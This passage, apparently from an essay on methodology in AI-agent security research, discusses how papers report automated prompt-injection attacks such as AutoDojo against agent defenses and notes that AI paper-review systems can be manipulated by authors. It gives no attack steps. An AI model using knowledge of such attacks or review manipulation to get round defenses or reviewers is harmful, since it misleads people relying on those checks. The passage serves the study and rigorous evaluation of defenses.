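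Some authors have started using such tools before publishing. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, reports trying AutoDojo with one model and finding that it succeeded little more often than the original attacks. The paper left AutoDojo out of its reported tests for that reason, and said that the observation applied only to that combination of attack and model. Disclosing this was better than omitting it, but the paper could also have given the success rate. Readers could then have compared it with AutoDojo's results against other defenses, which would help show whether the attack was weak or the defense was strong.

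Automated review of a paper's text is less reliable than an automated attack. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) reports that models just asked to list a paper's limitations often give generic criticisms or repeat what the authors already said. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that no widely adopted benchmark tests whether AI reviewers can find errors, and that authors can often manipulate AI review systems, including the paper's own. A conference could more safely use a model to check whether a paper states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and have a person verify the result.
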